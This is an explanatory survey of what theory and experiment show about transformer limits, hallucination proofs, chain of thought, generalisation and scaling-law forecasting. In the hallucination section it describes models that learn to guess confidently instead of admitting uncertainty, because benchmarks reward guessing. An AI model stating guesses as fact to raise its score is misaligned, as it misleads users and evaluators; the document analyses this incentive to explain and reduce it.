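Threshold circuits can compute parity without a running tally. For eight bits, one layer of gates checks whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. The count is exactly five if the "at least five" gate outputs 1 and the "at least six" gate outputs 0. The circuit then checks whether the count is one, three, five or seven. More bits require more gates but no more layers, so parity is in TC⁰. Two theorists, David Chiang and Peter Cholak, worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that computes parity in a single pass.

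Yet training doesn't find such weights for long strings. Researchers have repeatedly found that transformers have trouble learning parity, and that those that learn it on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, learn it easily. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories with the behaviour of trained models. In its experiments, small transformers couldn't even fit the parity examples they were trained on.

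Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on *sensitivity*, the number of bits in a given input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. A task's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all possible inputs. With 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Deciding whether most of the bits are ones has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the ones and zeros are nearly tied. Reporting the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

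Attention tends to average over positions, so a single bit in a string of n bits contributes only about 1/n of the result. For one bit to reverse the answer, the transformer has to magnify that contribution, which it can do with large weights or with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales the numbers in each layer. But this also magnifies any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, then on very long inputs almost any tiny random change to the weights changes the output substantially.

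This matters because training adjusts the weights in small steps. It can approach a solution gradually if nearby weights already give mostly right answers. For parity on long strings, the nearby weights are nearly useless, so hardly anything guides training towards weights that work. Even if training gets extremely close, the remaining error will make the answers unreliable once the strings are long enough. That would explain why models that have learned parity on short strings fail on longer ones.

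Hahn and Rofin tested the explanation by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then slightly changing their weights. For parity, the damage grew steadily with the length of the string. For the majority task, the first-bit task and a simple average, the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When a model wrote out a running tally, the damage stayed low even at a length of around 300. The theory predicts this because each entry in the tally depends only on the previous entry and the next bit.

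According to circuit theory, written steps help because they let a model solve problems outside TC⁰. But parity is already inside TC⁰, so on that theory the tally should be unnecessary. In Hahn and Rofin's account, the tally helps because it turns one highly sensitive task into many insensitive ones, each of which a model can learn in training.

The sensitivity theory has gaps too. Its main theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, without giving a length at which the result starts to apply. It covers transformers in which every position can use information from every other, whereas chatbots use a version in which each position can use information only from earlier ones. It also describes how fragile a solution is, not how training proceeds. Hahn and Rofin add that a preference for insensitive solutions may be harmless or even useful, depending on how sensitive real-world tasks are.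 Changing one letter in most prose, for instance, doesn't reverse the meaning.

### Must a language model make false statements?

Theorists have also tried to prove that language models will always *hallucinate*, or present something false as fact. Two of the best-known arguments have little in common beyond that word.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as any program that gives an output for every input, and they assume a "ground truth" that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. They define a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

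The proof starts with a list of models and a list of questions. It then defines a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. With a small change to the construction, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. A single model is a list of length one, so for any model there is some ground truth that it gets wrong.

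The proof doesn't depend on any feature of transformers or even of machine learning, so it applies equally to a search engine or a pocket calculator that someone uses to answer every possible question. The authors see this generality as a strength, since no future design or training method can avoid the result. But it also means the theorem can't be used to distinguish a model that is wrong half the time from one that is wrong once in a billion answers.

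The proof also defines the truth after the models are fixed, so it shows only that each model fails for some truth, which may not be the one people care about. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) partly fixes this weakness. It proves that there is a single standard of acceptable answers, possibly allowing several per question, for which every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Infinitely many errors can still be rare, though. For example, a model could get every one of the infinitely many questions longer than a million words wrong without any user noticing.

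Under Xu and colleagues' definition, each question has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would still hallucinate in their sense. They prove that no program can be right about everything, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests. Alan Turing similarly showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program can still avoid false answers to that question if it can decline the cases it can't settle.

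The second argument is statistical. An early version by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gives a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, even if their training data contains no errors. In 2025 they developed the idea with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two tasks, producing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. It starts with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Anyone can use a base model as a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability. If no judge could do well on some type of statement, the model must produce false ones. Roughly, its rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate as a judge, minus some correction terms.

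Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, for example, so a model can only guess a birthday that never appears in its training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once is a good guide to how many never appear at all, for the same reason that a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

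Unlike Xu and colleagues, they treat "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. They deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that the errors persist after further training partly because of how people test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

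The two arguments lead to different expectations about the next few years. Xu and colleagues' theorem holds whatever companies do. If Kalai and colleagues are right, false statements should become rarer when developers reward models for admitting uncertainty, and researchers can test this.

### From a theorem to a forecast

A transformer that must judge a proof in a single pass can't be right about every proof of every length if checking the proofs requires solving a problem outside TC⁰, such as evaluating long logical formulas. More training data won't change that. The limit no longer applies if the transformer can write out intermediate steps. A program can check a fully formal proof in textbook logic in polynomial time, because it only has to compare each line with the rules and the earlier lines. By Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 result, some idealised transformer that writes out its steps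 could therefore check such proofs perfectly. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the prose proofs that mathematicians usually write, because there is no mathematical definition of a gap that a competent reader can fill.

A proof that a model can't solve a problem on every input is little evidence of how well it does on typical ones. In a network with many random links, for example, almost every pair of points is connected, so a model that always answers "connected" will nearly always be right. Benchmarks are also finite, so a large enough transformer could in principle store every answer. A theorem about unlimited input lengths therefore can't rule out a particular benchmark score.

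Tools further weaken the link between the limits of a forward pass and what a model can do. A model that can run code can compute the parity of a million bits with one line of Python, and limits on the model's forward pass don't apply to the program it runs. Some theorists do try to draw conclusions about whole systems. For instance, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka's *Hallucination Stations* extends an argument about the computation in a forward pass to AI agents.

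A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show when developers will find them, or whether they ever will. A proof that no such weights exist applies only to the kind of system it describes, so a forecast based on it has to assume that companies will keep building that kind of system. Merrill and Sabharwal published their single-pass limit in 2022 and suggested that it might reveal an inherent weakness in the strategy of making models ever larger. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had released o1, which falls outside the limit because it writes long chains of thought before it answers.

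## Have theorists' predictions held for trained models?

A proof that suitable weights exist predicts how real models behave only if training can find those weights. In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories about transformers against trained models. For each of 19 tasks, they worked out whether each theory implies that the task is easy or hard, proving new results where the question was open. They then trained small transformers more than 13,000 times and gave most of the same tasks to five language models.

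### Seven theories and 19 tasks

All seven theories concern a single forward pass, and each one simplifies it differently.

| Theory | How it describes a transformer |
|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head looks at exactly one earlier position. The model can follow the order of events but can't count in cycles, such as odd and even |
| AC⁰ | A constant-depth circuit without threshold gates, which can't take a majority vote |
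| TC⁰ | A constant-depth circuit with threshold gates |
| C-RASP | A program that counts how many earlier positions have some property but can't look up a position by its content |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Many machines with small memories that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds and compute without limit in between |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | A reader who can carry only a small, fixed amount of information from the earlier part of a text to the later part |
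| Sensitivity | A learner that fails if a task's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input |

The tasks are puzzles of adjustable length:

- questions about a whole string of bits, such as whether all of them are 1, whether most are, and parity
- reporting the symbol at a given position, or combining two or three bits found in this way
- working out from examples which two or three hidden positions determine the answer
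- adding two binary numbers
- listing which brackets could legally come next in a nested expression
- following one, two or three "hops" through a sequence
- checking whether a network contains a given link, or whether a path joins two points

In a hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. In the sequence b c a b d a, the current symbol is the final a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. A second hop finds the earlier b, at the start of the sequence, and gives the c that follows it. Researchers think language models depend on one-hop lookups to pick up patterns from a prompt.

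Altabaa and colleagues ran three tests. In the *learning test*, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one length, up to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same length. In the *length test*, they trained transformers on inputs of up to 32 and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, the method of representing each token's position. The *language-model test* used GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the leading models of October 2026. The team switched reasoning off, so the models answered without writing out any steps.

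The grading was generous. For most tasks, a pass meant getting at least 90% of the way from the best constant guess to a perfect score. A task counted as easy if even one training run, or one of the five language models, passed at the greatest length.

### How many predictions held

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The last row shows the result of answering "hard" every time, which requires no theory.

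| | Learning test (19 tasks) | Length test (16 tasks) | Language-model test (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best in all three tests among the theories that cover every task, and for small transformers it clearly beat the simple rule. For language models, every theory did worse than the rule. The comparison slightly favors the rule, since nobody could know beforehand that most of the tasks would turn out hard. Altabaa and colleagues chose many tasks because the theories disagree about them, and models tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together, so these counts don't show how accurate a theory would be on other tasks.

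TC⁰ predicted the results less accurately than the rule in every test, but no result contradicts the theorem that a transformer can't do more in a single pass than TC⁰ circuits can. To get a prediction for every task, Altabaa and colleagues also had to assume that everything those circuits can do is easy for a transformer, which nobody has proved. Only two tasks count as hard under TC⁰, both about whether a path joins two points, and the models failed both in all three tests.

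Across the seven theories, "hard" predictions were right much more often than "easy" ones. Counting the entries in Altabaa and colleagues' table of predictions gives these shares:

| | Learning test | Length test | Language-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" predictions that were right | 85% | 79% | 95% |
| "Easy" predictions that were right | 57% | 49% | 16% |
| Tasks that turned out hard | 58% | 63% | 88% |

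A "hard" prediction was informative. In the learning test, 85% of the tasks predicted to be hard were hard, compared with 58% of all tasks. "Easy" predictions are weaker because some rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, which training may never find, and others mean only that no theorem in that framework rules out the task.

When transformers learned a task predicted to be hard, the theory had usually left out something real transformers can do. Majority voting is hard under star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO because they have no way to average over many positions. Small transformers learned it, and some could still do it on strings eight times longer than any they had trained on. Even one hop is hard under C-RASP, which allows averaging but not lookup by content, and transformers learned that too.

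Altabaa and colleagues also proved that this omission can make a program much larger. For one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, a C-RASP program has to grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ/m, while one ordinary attention head needs a width proportional only to m. At m = 20, 2ᵐ/m is about 52,000. They saw the same gap when they trained transformers with and without lookup by content on these tasks.

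### Right predictions with the wrong explanation

Altabaa and colleagues warn that a theory can predict a failure correctly and still be wrong about its cause. Parity counts as hard under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP because, on their assumptions, no weights can solve it for strings of every length. But the trained transformers failed even on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, few enough for a network to store all the answers. After training on 65,536 examples, the five networks correctly answered between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of those same examples, where guessing would get about 50%. The failure came from training, as Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory suggests.

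Another task, checking whether a link appears in a list, is hard by the star-free and C-RASP criteria, and small transformers failed to learn it when they saw only the final answer for each training example. The team then put the question before the list and labelled every link as matching or not. With those changes, the same kind of transformer learned the task at every length except 128, where it narrowly missed the pass mark. So suitable weights existed, but the original training hadn't found them.

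C-RASP is also credited with predicting that transformers would fail at two and three hops. The prediction rests on the claim that transformers can't look things up by content, but the ones that failed at two hops succeeded at one, which also requires such a lookup.

A forecaster who relies on a wrong explanation of a result can misjudge what would change it. Large language models passed the test of checking a list of links even without reasoning, but someone who thought the design of transformers prevented this would have expected them to fail as the small transformers did. The language models also failed tasks that the small transformers learned, such as majority voting and reporting the symbol at a given position in a long sequence. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of language models has to account for training data and methods as well as design.

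Switching reasoning on changed the results far more than the choice of theory did. With a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every length up to 128, though it still had trouble with brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the answer format they required, and between 3% and 25% of the addition answers ran out of space, depending on the format. The rule "always hard" got 15 of 17 right with reasoning off, but it would have been wrong about most tasks with reasoning on. The seven theories weren't meant to cover models with reasoning on, which are what most people asking about current AI have in mind.

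### Predicting when written steps will help

The theorems about chain of thought would lead one to expect GPT-5's improvement. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested a more specific prediction, that writing out steps should help a lot on problems with many dependent steps and hardly at all on questions that mostly require recall. He had three small open models from 2024 answer either immediately or after writing out their working.

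Showing their working raised models' accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. It raised accuracy by only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that Kurtulush had classed as needing few steps. He had thought it might lower scores on those tests, but it didn't. On a programming benchmark, it lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points and raised the largest model's by 23.2.

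The theorem that inspired the study doesn't itself predict any of these numbers. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer must fail at a certain chain of dependent steps when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, L the number of layers and n the prompt length. For the smallest model in the study, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344 and L is 28. The inequality then holds only for prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush's prompts ran to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so his results support the general idea behind the theorem rather than the theorem.

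Experimenters had found much of this pattern without the theorem. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who created GSM8K, reported that a model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer. A later review of more than 100 papers, which Kurtulush cites, found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. Anyone who had read that review could have made the same prediction without knowing any complexity theory.

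In 2019, before chain of thought became common, the theorists Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can carry out any computation. But their proof did not indicate how much a trained language model would gain from writing them, or on which benchmarks.

### Predicting success on longer inputs

Theorists have also tried to predict which tasks a transformer will handle on inputs longer than its training examples. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner, which picks the simplest transformer that fits the short examples, will also handle longer inputs if a suitable kind of C-RASP program can solve the task. Real training doesn't search for the simplest transformer, so their result could easily have failed in practice. In Altabaa and colleagues' length test, predictions based on C-RASP were correct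 for 13 of 16 tasks, while predicting "hard" for every task would have been correct for 10.

One of those successes involved a task with a single type of bracket and no limit on nesting, which a C-RASP program can solve by counting how many brackets have opened and closed. A transformer trained on inputs of length up to 32 handled inputs of length 256, but only in one of five runs for one of the 27 combinations, which used no positional encoding and put a start marker before the text. C-RASP also wrongly predicted success on longer inputs when nesting had a limit.

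No theory in the comparison explains which positional encoding will work, and different tasks needed different encodings. A theorist could have told a developer that a bracket task was worth attempting, but the developer would still have had to try many designs to find one that worked.

### Why do very large networks generalise at all?

The theories in that comparison are recent, and only sensitivity addresses learning. An older branch of learning theory asks how well a model that fits its training examples will do on new ones. Its classical guarantees have roughly this form:

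error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(capacity ÷ number of examples)

Capacity measures how wide a range of patterns the model could fit, and for neural networks it is usually at least about as large as the number of weights. For a network with 1.6 million weights trained on 50,000 images, the second term in the guarantee is more than 5, or 500%. An error rate can't exceed 100% anyway, so the guarantee is true but puts no useful limit on the network's error.

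In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that more careful calculation wouldn't fix the problem. They randomly relabeled 50,000 small photographs from ten categories. Standard networks still learned to reproduce every training label, although they did no better than chance on new images, which is 90% error. With the correct labels, a network of the same design got more than 85% of new images right. A guarantee that depends only on the network's capacity and the number of examples has to hold in both cases, so it can't put the error below 90% in either.

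The classical theorems are correct, but many people wrongly concluded from them that a network with far more weights than training examples would memorise those examples and do badly on anything new. A forecast of neural networks' success based on that conclusion would have been much too pessimistic.

Theorists have since explained part of the puzzle. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that for simple linear classifiers, the usual training procedure tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories, even though it isn't designed to and other boundaries fit the examples equally well. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described *double descent*, in which error on new data can fall as models grow, rise around the size at which they just fit the training data, and then fall again. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out conditions under which a linear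 model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well.

Others have made the guarantees more useful. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated a guarantee that took account of the particular weights produced by training. For a simple task with handwritten digits, it put the error at no more than roughly 20%, when the actual error was about 3%. That was an improvement on 500%, but a loose limit for an easy task. Researchers still cannot use learning theory to calculate, before training, how a large language model will score on a new benchmark.

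### *Perceptrons* and the reach of a theorem

People have overextended theorems about neural networks for more than half a century. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Their simplest example of a limit concerns parity for two bits. A unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It has to satisfy these conditions:

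- For the input 00 it must output 0, so t ≥ 0.
- For 10 and 01 it must output 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- For 11 it must output 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second condition implies that w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Minsky and Papert proved far more general results. For example, a perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one of its fixed detectors takes input from all n. They also proved that perceptrons whose detectors each take input from a limited number of points can't determine whether drawings of arbitrary size are connected.

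These proofs are correct, but a second layer removes the limit for two bits, because the network can then count the ones, as a threshold circuit does. In 1969, however, nobody had a good general method for training several layers. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

Many readers took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran later traced how this interpretation spread. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and used it to teach small networks parity. Minsky and Papert's theorems still held, but their hunch about deeper networks, which they had not proved, turned out to be wrong.

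### *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim in *Hallucination Stations* that language models can't correctly carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether someone else has. They extend this claim to *agents*, systems that use a language model to take actions on their own. Varin Sikka is at Stanford, and his father Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, is at the AI company Vianai. The paper attracted wide attention after Wired covered it. Vishal Sikka told Wired of such agents, "There is no way they can be reliable," according to Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which also reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed.

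The Sikkas start from the *time-hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, it states that a computer can solve more problems when it has enough extra time. For example, some yes-or-no problems are solvable in about n² steps but not in about n steps. A transformer performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the number of values that represent each token. This total doesn't depend on the prompt's content. In the Sikkas' measurements, a small Llama model always ran 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an algebra puzzle. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task of size n, with n less than N, that takes about n³ steps or more.

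*The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from the conference organiser Web Directions, accepts the proof but denies that it covers the systems people use. Agents write intermediate steps, run code and call other programs, so they aren't limited to a single pass. That objection is sound, but the essay accepts the proof too readily, because the proof has problems even for a model without tools.

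With a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, so a cubic task takes at most about 16³, or 4,096, steps. The model performs 109 billion operations, so a count of operations can't show that it will fail. It may still fail, because its operations follow a fixed pattern. The time-hierarchy argument applies only when the task needs more operations than the model performs, which for a cubic task means n³ must exceed N² × d.

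One of the Sikkas' examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens that can be formed from n different tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so the list quickly becomes too long for anyone to write. The Sikkas say that a model also can't correctly answer how many strings there are, but a model can work out nᵏ by multiplication without listing anything. For two tokens and strings of length ten, the answer is 1,024.

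The Sikkas also treat the computation used to produce one token as a limit on the whole answer, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens does much more computation than one that writes a single token. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve in about n³ steps can also be solved by some model that writes out its working, so the Sikkas' conclusion can't hold for all such models.

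The time-hierarchy theorem also concerns success on every input, so it doesn't establish how well a model does on typical ones. The Sikkas acknowledge that a model may give the right answer to a task beyond their limit. They count this as a hallucination too, because the model didn't carry out the task properly, but a customer who wanted the answer would count it as a success.

Their claim about checking has a similar problem. Their example is a delivery route through 20 cities that someone says is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean going through (20 − 1)!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. But Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method in 1962 that finds the shortest route in roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, about 420 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so checking eventually becomes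 impractical. For many other tasks, checking is far easier than finding the answer. Lean, for example, can check a formal proof line by line, even if finding the proof took years.

### Do longer answers and tools get around the limit?

Sikka and Sikka don't believe that longer answers let reasoning models escape the limit, though they present this as an intuition that they plan to analyse more rigorously. One of their reasons, that each step still has the same limited complexity, isn't convincing, because a long computation can consist of very simple steps, as the running tally for parity does. Their other reason is that models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks, which is a real constraint. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks,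 the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), so a model that writes out every move will need millions of tokens.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls on tasks that require exact tracking over many steps. In their puzzles, a model has to find a series of allowed moves that puts a set of items into a target order. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles needing 10 moves, 34% of those needing 30, and fewer than 10% of those needing more than 50.

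They describe this with an error rate of about 2% per move, which rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further move. The chance of completing m moves without an error is then at most about

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2)

For m = 10 this gives 77%, and for m = 30 it gives 34%. Guo and colleagues estimated both rates from the same accuracy figures, so the close match isn't a successful prediction. It does show how small errors can ruin a long chain of steps even when each step is easy.

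Across the 12 models that Guo and colleagues tested, tools raised accuracy on the puzzles from 17–42% with chain of thought alone to 76–94%. So the Sikkas have some reason to doubt that more written reasoning will be enough for long, exact computations. But their conclusion about agents doesn't follow, because an agent can write and run a short program to track the moves. Critics of the Apple study likewise objected that it had restricted the models' use of tools.

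The Sikkas partly agree. They acknowledge in their paper that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". According to Futurism, Vishal Sikka also told Wired that people can overcome a language model's limitations by building components around it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that any "LLM-based agent" will hallucinate on complex tasks, since agents usually have such components.

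*The ceiling problem*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, defends a stronger version of their claim, that engineering can raise the limit but never remove it. It suggests that a model that can't detect when it has reached its limit may fail to use a calculator when it needs one. That is a reasonable concern about agents, but the time-hierarchy theorem doesn't address it. How often a model calls a tool when it needs one depends on its training, and researchers can measure this by giving the model problems that require a tool and counting how often it calls one.

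## What can machine learning researchers measure and extrapolate?

Machine learning researchers can predict some properties of a model before its training finishes. They train a series of small models, measure them, and extend the pattern, called a *scaling law*, to a larger model. The best-established scaling laws concern *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

To calculate loss, a researcher takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A common form of the law is

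L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

- C is *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run.
- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.
- a sets the size of the part of the loss that more compute can remove.
- b sets how quickly that part shrinks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A team trains three models, each with ten times as much compute as the one before, and measures losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If each further increase brings 80% of the previous gain, the team can predict the next two models:

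| Compute (smallest run = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.50 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.52 (predicted) | 2.32 (predicted) |

If the gains after the first model continued forever, they would add up to 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.00. So E is 3.50 − 2.00 = 1.50, a is 2, and b is about 0.097, because 10^(−0.097) is 0.8.

Small errors grow when a team extrapolates this far. If the third loss had been 2.80 instead of 2.78, the same calculation would predict 2.41 for the largest model instead of 2.32. Real teams therefore use more than three runs. They also have to train all the models the same way, since the law describes one training recipe.

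### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company fitted the formula above to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data.

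OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, because loss doesn't measure whether a model can write a working program. This time it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

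OpenAI made this forecast in advance, and it concerned an ability that programmers care about. But OpenAI graded the forecast itself and published a plot for only one of the six groups. It also restricted the forecast to problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve, because a success rate near zero is very hard to estimate. People asking about future AI usually want to know about tasks that present models can't do at all, which the method didn't cover.

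OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models alone can't predict such abilities. If that is right, a company may not know what a model can do until after paying to train it.

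In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model earns credit only if all ten are right. If its chance of getting each token right improves steadily, its score still seems to take off from nothing:

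| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a formula from the same idea. If, as a model grows, the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the size of the model and c and α are constants. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has nearly the same form.

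The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A programmer needs the whole program to work, so the jump is real for her, whatever causes it. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause, researchers can predict the jump by using a finer measure than whether each answer is right or wrong. They can also give the model more attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time, which is much easier to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats the number of attempts as a setting researchers can adjust to make scores more predictable.

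Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a different reason, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% gets the question right if the other three have 10% each, but wrong if one of them has 35%. To predict the score, a researcher has to know how the probability of every wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

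### How many tasks follow a scaling law?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to check how often scores on particular tasks improve predictably as loss falls. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or had no trend.

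Small changes in the setup also mattered. Results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, were irregular in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in another team's. Both teams had trained models on the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training collections seemed better for a reading task.

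Lourie and colleagues drew the 39% from only two projects and counted sudden jumps as irregular even when a curve could describe them afterwards, so the figure isn't a general success rate for forecasts. They also cite work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly after researchers changed the scoring, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover every case. They say better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

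Two papers from 2026 report more accurate techniques. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. Both errors are small, but the network has earlier scores to work from. Prediction is harder when every small model scores about zero on a task.

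Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with that case by giving small models part of the solution. For example, they put a worked solution in the prompt and hide a random share of its words. A model that can't solve a problem alone may solve it with half the words visible. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get larger, and a larger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The team can therefore fit one curve to hint size and model size, and use it to predict how a large model will perform without hints.

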